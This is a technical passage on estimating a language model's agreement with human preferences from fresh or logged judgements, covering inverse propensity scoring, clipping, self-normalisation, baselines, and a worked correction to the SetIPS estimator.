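Published human evaluations range from a few hundred judgements to millions. *HAL* (2026) uses 326 comparisons by 69 people, who chatted with two models and chose the more human-like one. An evaluation of Basque-language models in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) collected 12,890 preferences from about 1,680 volunteers in two weeks, with prizes for the most active. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes the HUMAINE project, which recruited 23,404 participants at £9 an hour. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the HUMAINE leaderboard holds 174,000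 votes on 33 models. Those models form 528 pairs, so the average pair has about 330 votes. By Lee's formula, 330 votes are enough to reliably detect a win rate of 59% but not one of 53%. A ranking that pools votes across pairs can do better, but it has to assume a formula for how people choose.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, had collected more than three million votes by May 2025, but a new model still starts with none. In July 2026 Arena added automatic scores to use while human votes accumulate. An AI judge of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed, but it introduces a fitted model of the human. Reusing old judgements also avoids the wait, but whether it saves labels depends on how much precision the reweighting loses. A developer who knows the policy's probabilities can also get a lower-variance estimate from the same on-policy judgements.

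### Failures in what the policy itself writes

Besides being simple, on-policy collection has the advantage that people read what the policy actually writes. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child and doesn't mention the child's age. An existing dataset might contain two answers, one that gives a dose with a warning and one that gives a dose without it, and a label marking the better one. A new model could agree with the label but invent an age when it writes its own answer, and calculate a dose from it. Neither answer in the dataset contains that mistake, so testing the model on them cannot reveal it.

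*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes a general argument of this kind. It starts from the observation that principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" often conflict or fail to settle a case. Given an unclear request, a model may ask a question, answer tentatively, refuse, or offer something more limited. Each choice is a way of applying the principles, and how often the model makes it depends on the probabilities of its own responses. A dataset of fixed candidates is not sampled from those probabilities, so it cannot show how often the model would ask before answering. It also misses problems that build up over a conversation, where the model's earlier replies affect what comes later.

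Razeghi expresses the difference as a gap between two average losses. Let ℓ(x, y) be a measure of how bad response y is for query x, between 0 and L_max. The generative risk, R_gen, averages ℓ over the model's own responses, whose distribution together with the queries is P. The discriminative risk, R_disc, averages it over the dataset's responses to the same queries, with distribution Q. He proves that

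$$|R_{\text{gen}} - R_{\text{disc}}| \le 2 L_{\max}\, \mathrm{TV}(P, Q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of outcomes. For a loss that is never negative, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. In the three-response example, the distance between π and π₀ is 0.3. If c is a harmful response, π gives it 20% of the time and π₀ gives it 50% of the time, so an audit of π₀'s responses would overstate π's failure rate by exactly 30 points.

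The bound limits how large the gap can be but does not establish that there is one. Two language models rarely write the same long answer word for word, so the distance between them is close to its maximum of 1, and the bound then permits a gap of any size. Yet the two models might refuse dangerous requests equally often in different words, and an audit of refusals would then find no gap. Razeghi reports no experiment measuring how large the gaps are in practice. His discriminative risk also describes existing tests too narrowly. Since the loss depends only on the query and the response, its average over a fixed dataset is the same for every model. Actual tests on fixed candidates usually measure which candidate the model favours, and this varies between models.

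The argument is still a good reason to collect some judgements of the policy's own responses, even when a large log is available. Reweighting the log can correct for responses that the old policy gave too often or too rarely, but it can't account for mistakes that the new policy makes and the old one never did.

On-policy collection can also miss rare mistakes. With 500 queries and two responses to each, a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses has a 37% chance of not appearing. A failure that does appear may leave the count unchanged, because V(π) doesn't measure whether every response on a list is bad. If both answers to the parent invent an age, for example, we can detect the failure only by asking separately whether either answer is acceptable.

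## Reweighting judgements of another policy's responses

An unweighted count of the matches in an old log estimates the value of the logging policy, π₀. In the example with three responses, it averages 0.414, but the value of the evaluated policy, π, is 0.586.

The error comes entirely from how often each list appears. A person presumably judges the list ab in the same way whichever policy produced it, but π produces it 30% of the time and π₀ only 7.5%. For one query, the gap between the two values is

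$$V(\pi) - V(\pi_0) = \sum_A \left[\pi(A \mid x) - \pi_0(A \mid x)\right] r(x, A).$$

Because r lies between 0 and 1, Razeghi's bound applies here too, so the gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over lists. The gap equals this distance when r is 1 for every list that π produces more often than π₀, and 0 for every other list. In the example, π produces ab, ac and ba more often than π₀, by 0.225, 0.075 and 0.129, so the bound is their sum, 0.429.

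The developer can calculate this bound from the propensities before anyone judges any responses. If the bound were 0.01, the old count would be wrong by at most one percentage point and would probably be accurate enough. A bound of 0.429 is of little use. It is also pessimistic, because a person could only produce a gap that large by preferring a in the list ab but b in the list ba. Someone who ignores the order can produce a gap of at most 0.171 in this example, which is the actual gap.

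### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects the proportions by giving each logged judgement a weight. The derivation starts from the policy value for a single query, then multiplies and divides each term by the logging policy's propensity:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\pi) &= \sum_A \pi(A \mid x)\, r(x, A) \\
&= \sum_A \pi_0(A \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)}\, r(x, A) \\
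&= \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi_0}\left[w(A)\, r(x, A)\right], \qquad w(A) = \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is an average over lists that π₀ produces, and the log contains exactly such lists. The developer doesn't know the mean reward of a list, but the log records whether there was a match, mₜ, and this averages r. Putting the match in place of the mean reward, and averaging over the n records, gives the estimator:

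$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} w_t\, m_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi(A_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_0(A_t \mid x_t)}.$$

The proof by Bhargava and colleagues that this is unbiased differs from their on-policy proof by one step, in which the logging policy's propensity cancels:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)] &= \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{A_t \sim \pi_0}\left[w_t\, r(x_t, A_t)\right] \\
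&= \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \sum_A \pi_0(A \mid x_t)\, \frac{\pi(A \mid x_t)}{\pi_0(A \mid x_t)}\, r(x_t, A) \\
&= \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \sum_A \pi(A \mid x_t)\, r(x_t, A) = V(\pi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The cancellation works if π₀ can produce every list that π can and the developer has the correct propensities for both. The proof doesn't use a formula for how people choose.

This is Horvitz and Thompson's survey estimator with π(A) in the numerator instead of 1, because the developer wants an average that weights each list A in proportion to π(A). *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the estimator in this form for any policy that chooses at random, with general formulas for its bias and variance.

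Suppose that every query in a log of 1,000 records is like the example. On average the log would contain the following lists:

| List | Weight | Records in 1,000 | Is the first response the favourite? | Weighted matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 4 | 75 | yes | 300 |
| ac | 1.6 | 125 | yes | 200 |
| ba | 2.5 | 86 | no | 0 |
| bc | 0.4 | 214 | yes | 86 |
| ca | 0.625 | 200 | no | 0 |
| cb | 0.25 | 300 | no | 0 |

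The unweighted count is 75 + 125 + 214 = 414 matches. The weighted matches add up to 586, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct value, 0.586.

### The price in judgements

An on-policy judgement contributes either 0 or 1 to the estimate. A logged judgement in the example contributes 0, 0.4, 1.6 or 4, and this wider spread raises the variance. For one logged judgement, the variance is

$$
\begin{aligned}
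\mathrm{Var}(w\,m) &= \sum_A \pi(A)\, w(A)\, r(A) - V(\pi)^2 \\
&= (0.300 \times 4 + 0.200 \times 1.6 + 0.086 \times 0.4) - 0.586^2 \\
&= 1.211.
\end{aligned}
$$

An on-policy judgement has a variance of 0.586 × 0.414 = 0.243, so it is as informative as about five logged ones. If the developer's 5,000 logged comparisons were all like the example, they would give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, the same as about 1,000 judgements of the new model's own lists.

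Most of the variance comes from a single list, ab. In a log of 1,000 records, the number of ab lists typically differs from the expected 75 by about eight, and each one counts four times. This moves the estimate by about three points, compared with a total standard error of 3.5.

Dudík and colleagues split the variance into parts for a policy that always gives the same answer to a given query. Suppose π always produces the same list, π₀ produces that list with probability q, and people prefer its first response with probability r. Leaving aside differences between queries, the variance of one logged judgement is

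$$\frac{r(1 - r)}{q} + \frac{1 - q}{q}\, r^2.$$

If q is 1/20 and r is 0.6, the two terms are 4.8 and 6.84, and their total is nearly 49 times the on-policy variance of 0.24. The first term comes from the judges' inconsistency or disagreement, magnified by the weights. The second term remains even when everyone agrees. If people always preferred the first response, an on-policy count would return exactly 1 every time, but the IPS estimate would still have a variance of 19 per judgement, because it depends on how many of the logged lists happened to be the right one. The second term is also easier to reduce than the first.

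### What the effective sample size leaves out

Researchers often summarise a set of weights by its effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted observations to which it is roughly equivalent. Landesberg and Narayan use the standard formula:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2} \approx \frac{n}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

The variance of the weights in the example is 1.187, so by the formula one fresh judgement is worth 2.2 logged ones. The developer's 5,000 comparisons would then be worth about 2,300 fresh judgements, more than twice the true figure for IPS.

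The formula contains the weights but not the outcomes. IPS adds up the weights of matches, and in the example the large weights fall mostly on matches, so the estimate is more variable than the weights alone would suggest. If the person's preferences were reversed, so that they preferred c to b and b to a, the weights and the ESS would stay the same. But the heaviest list, ab, would contribute nothing, and the variance per judgement would be 0.461 instead of 1.211, making one fresh judgement worth 1.9 logged ones.

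In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and work through the approximations behind it. One of them removes the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. The formula also approximates the factor for a different estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. For that estimator the true factor in the example is 2.0, so 2.2 is fairly close. Elvira and colleagues still consider the approximation too loose to rely on. For instance, the effective sample size it gives never falls below 1, even when the estimator's variance is infinite.

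A small log may also omit a list entirely: with ten records, there is a 46% chance that the list ab doesn't appear. In logs without ab, the IPS estimate averages 0.31, far below the true value, yet the ESS tends to be higher because the remaining weights are more equal. A low ESS is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high ESS is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### Sharing one log among several policies

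If the developer has to collect the log and needs five logged judgements to match one fresh one, evaluating a single policy from the log takes five times as many judgements as evaluating it directly. But the same log can be reused for any number of policies. Suppose the developer needs the precision of N fresh judgements for each of several new policies, all about as far from π₀ as π is. Collecting fresh judgements takes N per policy, while one log of 5N covers all the policies, so the log takes fewer judgements in total when there are more than five policies. The ten checkpoints that would need 41,000 fresh judgements could share a log of about 20,500.

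If the log already exists, it costs no further judging, and the developer only has to decide whether the estimate is precise enough. The exchange rate depends on how far the new policy is from the old one:

| New policy's probabilities for a, b and c | Policy value | Total variation distance from π₀ | Logged judgements worth one fresh one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.529 | 0.286 | 2.6 |
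| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (π) | 0.586 | 0.429 | 5.0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.811 | 0.603 | 18 |

Three possible responses make for mild weights, and long responses can produce far more extreme ones.

Estimates from the same log also have correlated errors. If ab happens to appear too often in the log, the estimates for all three policies in the table will be too high. The errors for the first two policies have a correlation of 0.97. Ten good results from one log are therefore much weaker evidence than ten good results from separate studies, and chance errors in the log could make every new policy look better than a baseline that the developer measured elsewhere.

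This correlation helps when the developer wants to know which of two new policies is better, because shared errors cancel in the difference. The first two policies have values 5.7 points apart. In the difference between their IPS estimates, each record's weight is the difference between its weights under the two policies, which is 1.33 for ab, 0 for ac and −0.2 for bc. The variance of the difference is 0.139 per logged judgement, compared with 0.492 for separate fresh judgements of each policy, even though each fresh judgement is more informative about its own policy. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 330 logged judgements, or about 1,180 fresh ones for each policy. A log can therefore require fewer judgements than fresh collection even when there are only two policies to compare, if they are similar. The reduction is this large partly because these two policies differ mainly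 in how often they produce one list.

None of this applies to a policy the developer built from the same records. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that IPS stays unbiased only if the evaluated policy doesn't depend on the samples in the estimate. Training a model on the log breaks this condition. Choosing the highest scorer among 50 candidates causes a similar problem, since part of its score is probably due to luck. The developer can avoid both problems by setting aside part of the log for a final estimate.

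### Clipping

A few large weights cause most of the variance, so one remedy is to clip them, which means replacing every weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 2, the weight of ab falls from 4 to 2. The weight of ba also falls, but ba contributes nothing. The variance per judgement drops from 1.211 to 0.464.

The average estimate also drops, to 0.436, so clipping introduces a bias of −0.15. Dudík and colleagues' bias formula gives the same figure. Clipping ab's weight at 2 has the same effect as assuming that π₀ produces ab with probability 0.15 instead of 0.075, so ab contributes only half of the 0.300 it should.

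The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 0.0225 + 0.464/n with clipping and 1.211/n without it. Clipping is therefore more accurate than plain IPS when there are fewer than about 33 judgements, and less accurate when there are more.

Even below 33 judgements, this limit is a poor choice. The unweighted count, with a bias of −0.171 and a variance of 0.243, is more accurate than the clipped estimate up to 32 judgements. A limit of 3 does better. It has a bias of −0.075 and a variance of 0.768, and is more accurate than both plain IPS and the unweighted count between about 22 and 79 judgements. But working this out requires the true value, which the developer doesn't have. *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking* describes the need to tune such a limit as a practical drawback of clipping.

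Clipping can also put policies in the wrong order. Since the outcomes are 0 or 1, clipping can only lower an estimate, and it does so most when the new policy often gives good lists that the old one rarely gave. The three policies in the table have true values of 0.529, 0.586 and 0.811, but with a limit of 2 they would score 0.479, 0.436 and 0.411 on average, which reverses their ranking however much data is collected.

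### Self-normalisation

The weights average 1 over repeated logs, because the sum of π₀(A) × π(A)/π₀(A) over all lists is 1. In any particular log their average will be a little higher or lower. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, proposed an estimator for learning from logged feedback that corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

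$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Suppose a log of 1,000 records matches the earlier table except that it has 15 more ab lists and 15 fewer cb lists. Plain IPS gives 0.646, which is 6 points too high. The weights now average 1.056, and an average above 1 suggests that the log over-represents lists favoured by π. Dividing the IPS estimate by this average gives 0.611.

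Li and colleagues' replay method for news recommendation is a special case. With 20 equally likely stories, each kept visit has weight 20 and each discarded visit has weight 0, so the 20s cancel and the estimate is the click rate over the kept visits.

Self-normalisation introduces some bias, because the average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages. With one record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the raw outcome, which averages 0.414. The bias shrinks quickly as records are added. In the example it is roughly −0.27/n for n judgements, so with 100 judgements it is about 0.3 points, while the standard error is 7 points. The bias from clipping at a fixed limit stays the same however long the log is.

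Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance of the self-normalised estimate in large samples. It is equivalent to averaging w²(m − V)², which comes to 0.484 per judgement in the example. This is less than half the variance of plain IPS, so matching the precision of one fresh judgement takes two logged judgements instead of five. For the policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it takes 1.4 instead of 18. Plain IPS needed so many for that policy mostly because the total weight fluctuates, and self-normalisation removes the effect of those fluctuations.

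Unlike plain IPS, the self-normalised estimate also can't exceed 1. Three ab lists in a log of ten alone contribute 1.2 to the IPS estimate. This matters when a developer uses the estimate to choose or train a policy, because a policy can get a high IPS score by giving high probability to whichever lists are in the log, which raises their total weight. *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (2019) calls this "propensity overfitting" and describes the self-normalised estimator as a response to it.

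Self-normalisation does not always reduce the error. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) reports synthetic experiments in which it helped when some weights were very large, made little difference in another setting, and slightly increased the error in a third. It also does slightly worse in the running example if the person's preferences are reversed. Plain IPS then has a variance of 0.461, and the self-normalised estimator still has 0.484.

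### Subtracting a baseline

Jeunen and Gupta compare self-normalisation with an estimator that subtracts a constant β from each outcome before weighting it and adds β back at the end:

$$\hat V_{\beta}(\pi) = \beta + \frac{1}{n} \sum_t w_t (m_t - \beta).$$

This estimator is exactly unbiased for any β that the developer fixes in advance, because the weights average 1 and the two β terms cancel on average. Plain IPS is the case β = 0. With β = 1, the estimator averages the weighted failures and subtracts the result from 1. Every judgement is either a match or a failure, so both versions estimate the same quantity, but in the example β = 1 reduces the variance from 1.211 to 0.461. Much of the variance of plain IPS came from adding up the outcomes that carried the large weights.

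The best constant is β\* = Cov(w, wm)/Var(w), which is 0.816 in the example. Jeunen and Gupta prove that, in large samples, self-normalisation behaves like a baseline of β = V(π). It therefore does worse than β\* unless V(π) = β\*.

| Estimator, in the running example | Bias | Variance per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted count | −0.171 | 0.243 |
| Plain IPS | 0 | 1.211 |
| IPS with weights clipped at 2 | −0.15 | 0.464 |
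| IPS with weights clipped at 3 | −0.075 | 0.768 |
| Self-normalised IPS | about −0.27/n | 0.484 |
| Baseline β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.539 |
| Baseline β = 1 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Best baseline, β = 0.816 | 0 | 0.421 |

In practice the developer has to estimate β\*. Estimating it from the same log reintroduces a bias of order 1/n, comparable to that of self-normalisation. Jeunen and Gupta suggest removing this bias by splitting the log into parts, so that no judgement is used both to estimate the baseline and to estimate the value with that baseline. They consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs and prefer an estimated baseline once a modest amount of data is available. When the two policies are close, the choice between these methods hardly matters.

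A fixed baseline of 0.5 requires no estimation, and in the example it removes more than half the variance of plain IPS. With the best baseline, about 1.7 logged judgements are as informative as one fresh one, so even if the developer had to collect the log specially, using it to evaluate two policies would take fewer judgements than collecting fresh ones for each.

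## Using which responses were shown and ignoring their order

Some of the variance of plain IPS comes from the order in which the old model listed its responses. In the running example, the person saw a and b in about 161 of 1,000 logged records, and prefers a in all of them. But the old model listed a first in only 75, each of which adds 4 to the IPS total. It listed b first in the other 86, which add nothing.

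If the person would have chosen a in either order, the developer can give each of the 161 records the average contribution, 300/161, or about 1.86. The total is still 300, but it no longer changes when a log happens to contain a few more ab lists and a few fewer ba lists. Bhargava and colleagues base two estimators on this idea, both of which assume that a person's choice depends only on which responses they saw.

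### The set estimator and SetIPS

Let S be the set of K responses on a list, without their order. The probability that a policy produces the set is the sum over all K! orders of the same responses, written Π(S):

$$\nu(S \mid x) = \sum_{A \in \Pi(S)} \pi(A \mid x).$$

For {a, b}, the evaluated policy's probability is 0.300 + 0.214 = 0.514.

When people have judged the evaluated policy's own responses, the set estimator replaces the match, which is 0 or 1, with a probability:

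$$\hat V_{\text{set}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \pi(a_t^{*} \mid S_t, x_t), \qquad \pi(a \mid S, x) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\sum_{b \in S} \pi(b \mid x)}.$$

Here a\*ₜ is the person's favourite on query t, and π(a | S, x) is the policy's probability of a, rescaled so the probabilities in the set sum to one. If the person picks a from {a, b}, the record contributes 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 whichever response the policy listed first.

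SetIPS applies the same idea to a log from another policy, with a weight for each set:

$$\hat V_{\text{SetIPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t W(S_t)\, \pi(a_t^{*} \mid S_t, x_t), \qquad W(S) = \frac{\nu(S \mid x)}{\nu_0(S \mid x)}.$$

Neither formula depends on the order of the list. A developer can therefore use a log that records which two answers people saw and which one they preferred, even if it doesn't record which answer the old model drew first.

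| Set | Probability under π | Probability under π₀ | Set weight | Weights of its two lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.514 | 0.161 | 3.2 | 4 and 2.5 |
| {a, c} | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1 | 1.6 and 0.625 |
| {b, c} | 0.161 | 0.514 | 0.31 | 0.4 and 0.25 |

A set's weight is the average of its lists' weights, with each list counted as often as π₀ produces it, so the set's weight lies between the smallest and largest of its lists' weights. The two policies produce {a, c} equally often and differ only in how they order it, so its weight is 1.

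In this example, the set weights vary only slightly less than the list weights, with a variance of 1.021 instead of 1.187. On long text the two kinds of weight may not differ at all, because a policy is then about equally likely to produce a pair in either order.

The set weights get closer to 1 as the list covers more of the possible responses. When K = L, every list contains every response, so both policies produce the same set with probability 1 and the set weight is always 1. With all three responses on the list in the example, the list weights still range from 0.25 to 4, but the set weights are all 1. If a developer keeps a fixed pool of seven answers to each query and asks people to pick the best of the seven, the old model has no influence on which answers people see. SetIPS is then the average probability that the new model gives to people's favourites, and the developer can reuse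 the judgements for any model that chooses from the same pool.

### A check of the unbiasedness claim

Bhargava and colleagues state in Lemmas 4 and 5 that the set estimator and SetIPS are unbiased for V(π). This is generally false when K is smaller than L. The calculation below is not in their paper, but it uses only the list probabilities from the running example, so a reader can repeat it by hand.

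The policy produces ab with probability 0.300 and ba with probability 0.214. Given that the list contains a and b, the probability that a came first is therefore 0.300/0.514, or 0.583. The set estimator uses 0.625 instead.

| Set | Probability under π | Chance that the favourite came first | Rescaled probability of the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.514 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| {a, c} | 0.325 | 0.615 | 0.714 |
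| {b, c} | 0.161 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Average over sets | | 0.586 | 0.650 |

The set estimator averages 0.650, which is 6.4 points above V(π) = 0.586. SetIPS also averages 0.650, because its weights correctly restore the proportions in which π produces the sets, but the quantity it averages over those sets is wrong. More data will not reduce this bias.

The two probabilities differ because the second response on a list gives information about the first. A list that starts with b continues with a 71% of the time, since a is the most likely response left, while a list that starts with a continues with b 60% of the time. Learning that the list contains both is therefore some evidence that b came first, which lowers the probability that a came first from 0.625 to 0.583. When K = L, every list contains the same responses, so the set provides no evidence about the order and the two probabilities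 agree.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020) make the same distinction in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, which is about a different problem, reducing noise in training machine learning models. They warn in a footnote that, once we know which responses are in the sample, their order does not follow a Plackett-Luce model restricted to those responses. The restricted model would give 0.625.

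In the proofs of Lemmas 4 and 5, the error is in the last step, which replaces the average of π(a\* | S, x) with V(π). The proof of Lemma 6 writes this step out in full:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a^{*} \mid S, x) \mid x, S\right] = \frac{1}{\nu(S \mid x)} \sum_{A \in \Pi(S)} r(x, A)\, \pi(A \mid x).$$

For the set {a, b}, the left side is 0.625 and the right side is 0.583.

According to Lemma 6, SetDR, a doubly robust estimator that adds a fitted model of the human to SetIPS, is unbiased if either the fitted model or the propensities are correct. In the example, it is 6.4 points too high even when both are correct. The fitted model alone would then give the correct value, 0.586. SetDR adds a correction that should average zero but averages 0.064, because it compares an outcome based on rescaled probabilities (0.625 for {a, b}) with a prediction based on list probabilities (0.583).

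The paper's other proofs, for the on-policy count, IPS over lists and the ordinary doubly robust estimator, do not use the rescaled probabilities, so they are not affected. The workshop's page for the paper has no correction.

For pairs, the rescaled probability is at least as far from one half as the correct one. The published estimators therefore exaggerate how strongly a policy agrees or disagrees with people. For π₀, which mostly favours the responses this person likes least, the set estimator averages 0.350 when the true value is 0.414. For the policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it averages 0.880 instead of 0.811. The policies in the running example stay in the right order, but this is not guaranteed for other policies.

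### Repairing the estimator

The simplest repair is to use the correct conditional probability. Let q(a | S, x) be the probability that a came first, given that the policy produced the set S:

$$q(a \mid S, x) = \frac{1}{\nu(S \mid x)} \sum_{\substack{A \in \Pi(S) \\ a_1 = a}} \pi(A \mid x).$$

For pairs, this simplifies to

$$q(a \mid \{a, b\}, x) = \frac{1 - \pi(b \mid x)}{2 - \pi(a \mid x) - \pi(b \mid x)},$$

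which is 0.7/1.2, or 0.583, in the example. With q in place of the rescaled probability, a record in which the person picks a from {a, b} contributes 3.2 × 0.583 = 1.87 to SetIPS. This is the average contribution of the 161 records at the start of the section.

The corrected SetIPS is unbiased. For a single query, leaving out x,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{SetIPS}}(\pi)] &= \sum_S \nu_0(S)\, \frac{\nu(S)}{\nu_0(S)} \sum_{a \in S} P(a^{*} = a \mid S)\, q(a \mid S) \\
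&= \sum_S \sum_{a \in S} P(a^{*} = a \mid S) \sum_{\substack{A \in \Pi(S) \\ a_1 = a}} \pi(A) \\
&= \sum_A \pi(A)\, r(A) = V(\pi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line assumes that people ignore the order, because otherwise the mean reward of a list would not equal the probability that its first response is the favourite from the set. The same replacement fixes the on-policy set estimator and SetDR.

The corrected estimator replaces each IPS contribution with its average over the orders in which π₀ could have listed the same responses. This is called Rao-Blackwellisation. It keeps the estimator's mean and removes the variance that comes from the order, so the variance can never exceed that of plain IPS. In the example, the variance per judgement drops from 1.211 to 0.354, so about 1.5 logged judgements give as much precision as one fresh match count, compared with five for plain IPS.

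Subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5, as with plain IPS, reduces the variance much further:

| Estimator, in the running example | Average | Variance per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IPS | 0.586 | 1.211 |
| SetIPS as published | 0.650 | 0.404 |
| SetIPS with q | 0.586 | 0.354 |
| SetIPS with q, baseline 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.0085 |
| Fresh judgements, counting matches | 0.586 | 0.243 |
| Fresh judgements, set estimator with q | 0.586 | 0.0007 |

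With the baseline, a logged judgement is far more informative than a fresh one that the developer merely counts. When people ignore the order, the policy's own probabilities already imply that V(π) is between 0.414 and 0.586, whatever people prefer. Counting makes no use of this bound, and it adds noise from the policy's nearly even random choice of which response to list first. The estimators that use q remove this noise, so the judgements are needed only to locate V(π) within that 17-point range.

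Another reason the variances are tiny is that the person is perfectly consistent. If the person picked the less preferred response 20% of the time, the variance would be 0.013 for the logged judgements with a baseline and 0.005 for the fresh judgements with q, both still much smaller than the count's 0.247.

Computing q for longer lists takes more work, because the number of orders grows from 2 for pairs to 5,040 for seven responses. Kool and colleagues give a faster method based on the same Gumbel noise that can generate the lists. They report that for a moderately sized model, running and training the model takes more computation than calculating these probabilities. They also found that their estimator, which averages over orders in the same way, is a special case of one Murthy published in 1957 for estimating population totals from surveys.

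### Changing the value instead

The other repair keeps the published formula and changes what it is supposed to estimate. Define the new value as the probability that the policy, choosing within the set in proportion to its probabilities, picks the person's favourite:

$$U(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \sum_S \nu(S \mid x_t) \sum_{a \in S} P(a^{*} = a \mid x_t, S)\, \pi(a \mid S, x_t).$$

In principle, a developer could make this choice by having the policy produce K responses and then respond again until it repeats one of them. U(π) is the probability that the repeated response is the favourite, which is 0.650 in the example. SetIPS as published is an unbiased estimator of U(π). SetDR would also need to use rescaled probabilities in the fitted model's predictions.

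The two values can be very different when responses are improbable. Suppose the person prefers a to b:

| Probability of a | Probability of b | Chance that a came first, used in V | Share of a within the pair, used in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.667 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 in a billion | 2 in 100 billion | 0.500 | 0.990 |

V(π) for pairs stays near one half on long text, while U(π) still varies. Some of that variation has little to do with what users receive, so it is a weaker reason to prefer U than it may seem.

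Suppose a model gives a helpful answer half the time and an unhelpful one otherwise. The helpful answer comes in 100 wordings with probability 0.5% each, and the unhelpful one in 10,000 wordings with probability 0.005% each. People always prefer a helpful answer and don't care about the wording. V(π) is then about 0.501, but U(π) is about 0.745, because each helpful wording is 100 times as probable as each unhelpful one. If we swap the numbers of wordings, U(π) falls to about 0.255, although users still get a helpful answer half the time. The win rate against a fixed opponent would be the same in both cases.

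The choice between U and V can also change which policy looks better. A policy that gives only a and b, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, scores 0.6 on both, so it beats the model with 100 helpful wordings on V but loses to it on U. Neither solves the problem of lists on which every response is bad, since the policy that gives b 90% of the time and c 10% of the time scores 0.9 on both.

For short answers, using q is the better repair because it keeps the value's original meaning and has lower variance in the example. If people choose from a fixed pool, the two repairs are identical. On long text, q gives a precise estimate, but the number being estimated is close to one half for every policy, so a developer would do better to estimate a win rate.

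### Whether more probable text is what people prefer

The probabilities of two long texts usually differ by a large factor. If one answer has 100 tokens and another has 120, and a model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the shorter answer is 87 times as probable. The rescaled probability is then close to 0 or 1, and U(π) for pairs is nearly the probability that a person prefers the more probable of the policy's two responses.

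Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured a similar quantity on existing datasets in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They define a model's ranking accuracy as the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, four well-known models ranked 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

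Length is probably part of the reason. Chen and colleagues point out that the preferred response is usually the longer one, and that extra tokens lower a text's probability. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, the same four models scored 53% or 54%. But they doubt that the adjusted score means much in practice, because it is unclear how to generate text from the adjusted probabilities.

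These results are surprising because some popular training methods are meant to teach this ranking. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, starts from a reference model and trains it on comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Chen and colleagues calculate that perfect training by DPO or by reinforcement learning from human feedback would have produced far higher accuracies, with medians of 93% to 99% across settings before any adjustment for length.

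They attribute much of the gap to the reference model's own mistakes. If it gives the rejected response eᶜ times the probability of the preferred one, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its DPO loss on that pair falls to

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta c}}$$

or below, where β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss has to fall from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.13. About 90 extra tokens with a probability of 0.8 each would be enough to produce a c of 20. In an experiment with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time it reached its lowest loss on held-out data.

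Ranking accuracy also differs from U(π) in that it uses whatever pairs are in the dataset, while U(π) compares responses that the policy itself produces. Zhang and Ranganath object to this because the model may hardly ever produce either response in a pair. A model could become very good at recognising which of two existing texts people prefer without being able to write a good one.

The relationship between ranking accuracy and win rate seems to depend on how far training has moved the model from the reference model. Chen and colleagues tracked both measures during DPO training, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses. The two rose together at first, but once the model had moved far enough, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Ranking accuracy may therefore be a useful sign of progress early in training, but a developer who used it to choose the final model could pick one that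 writes worse.

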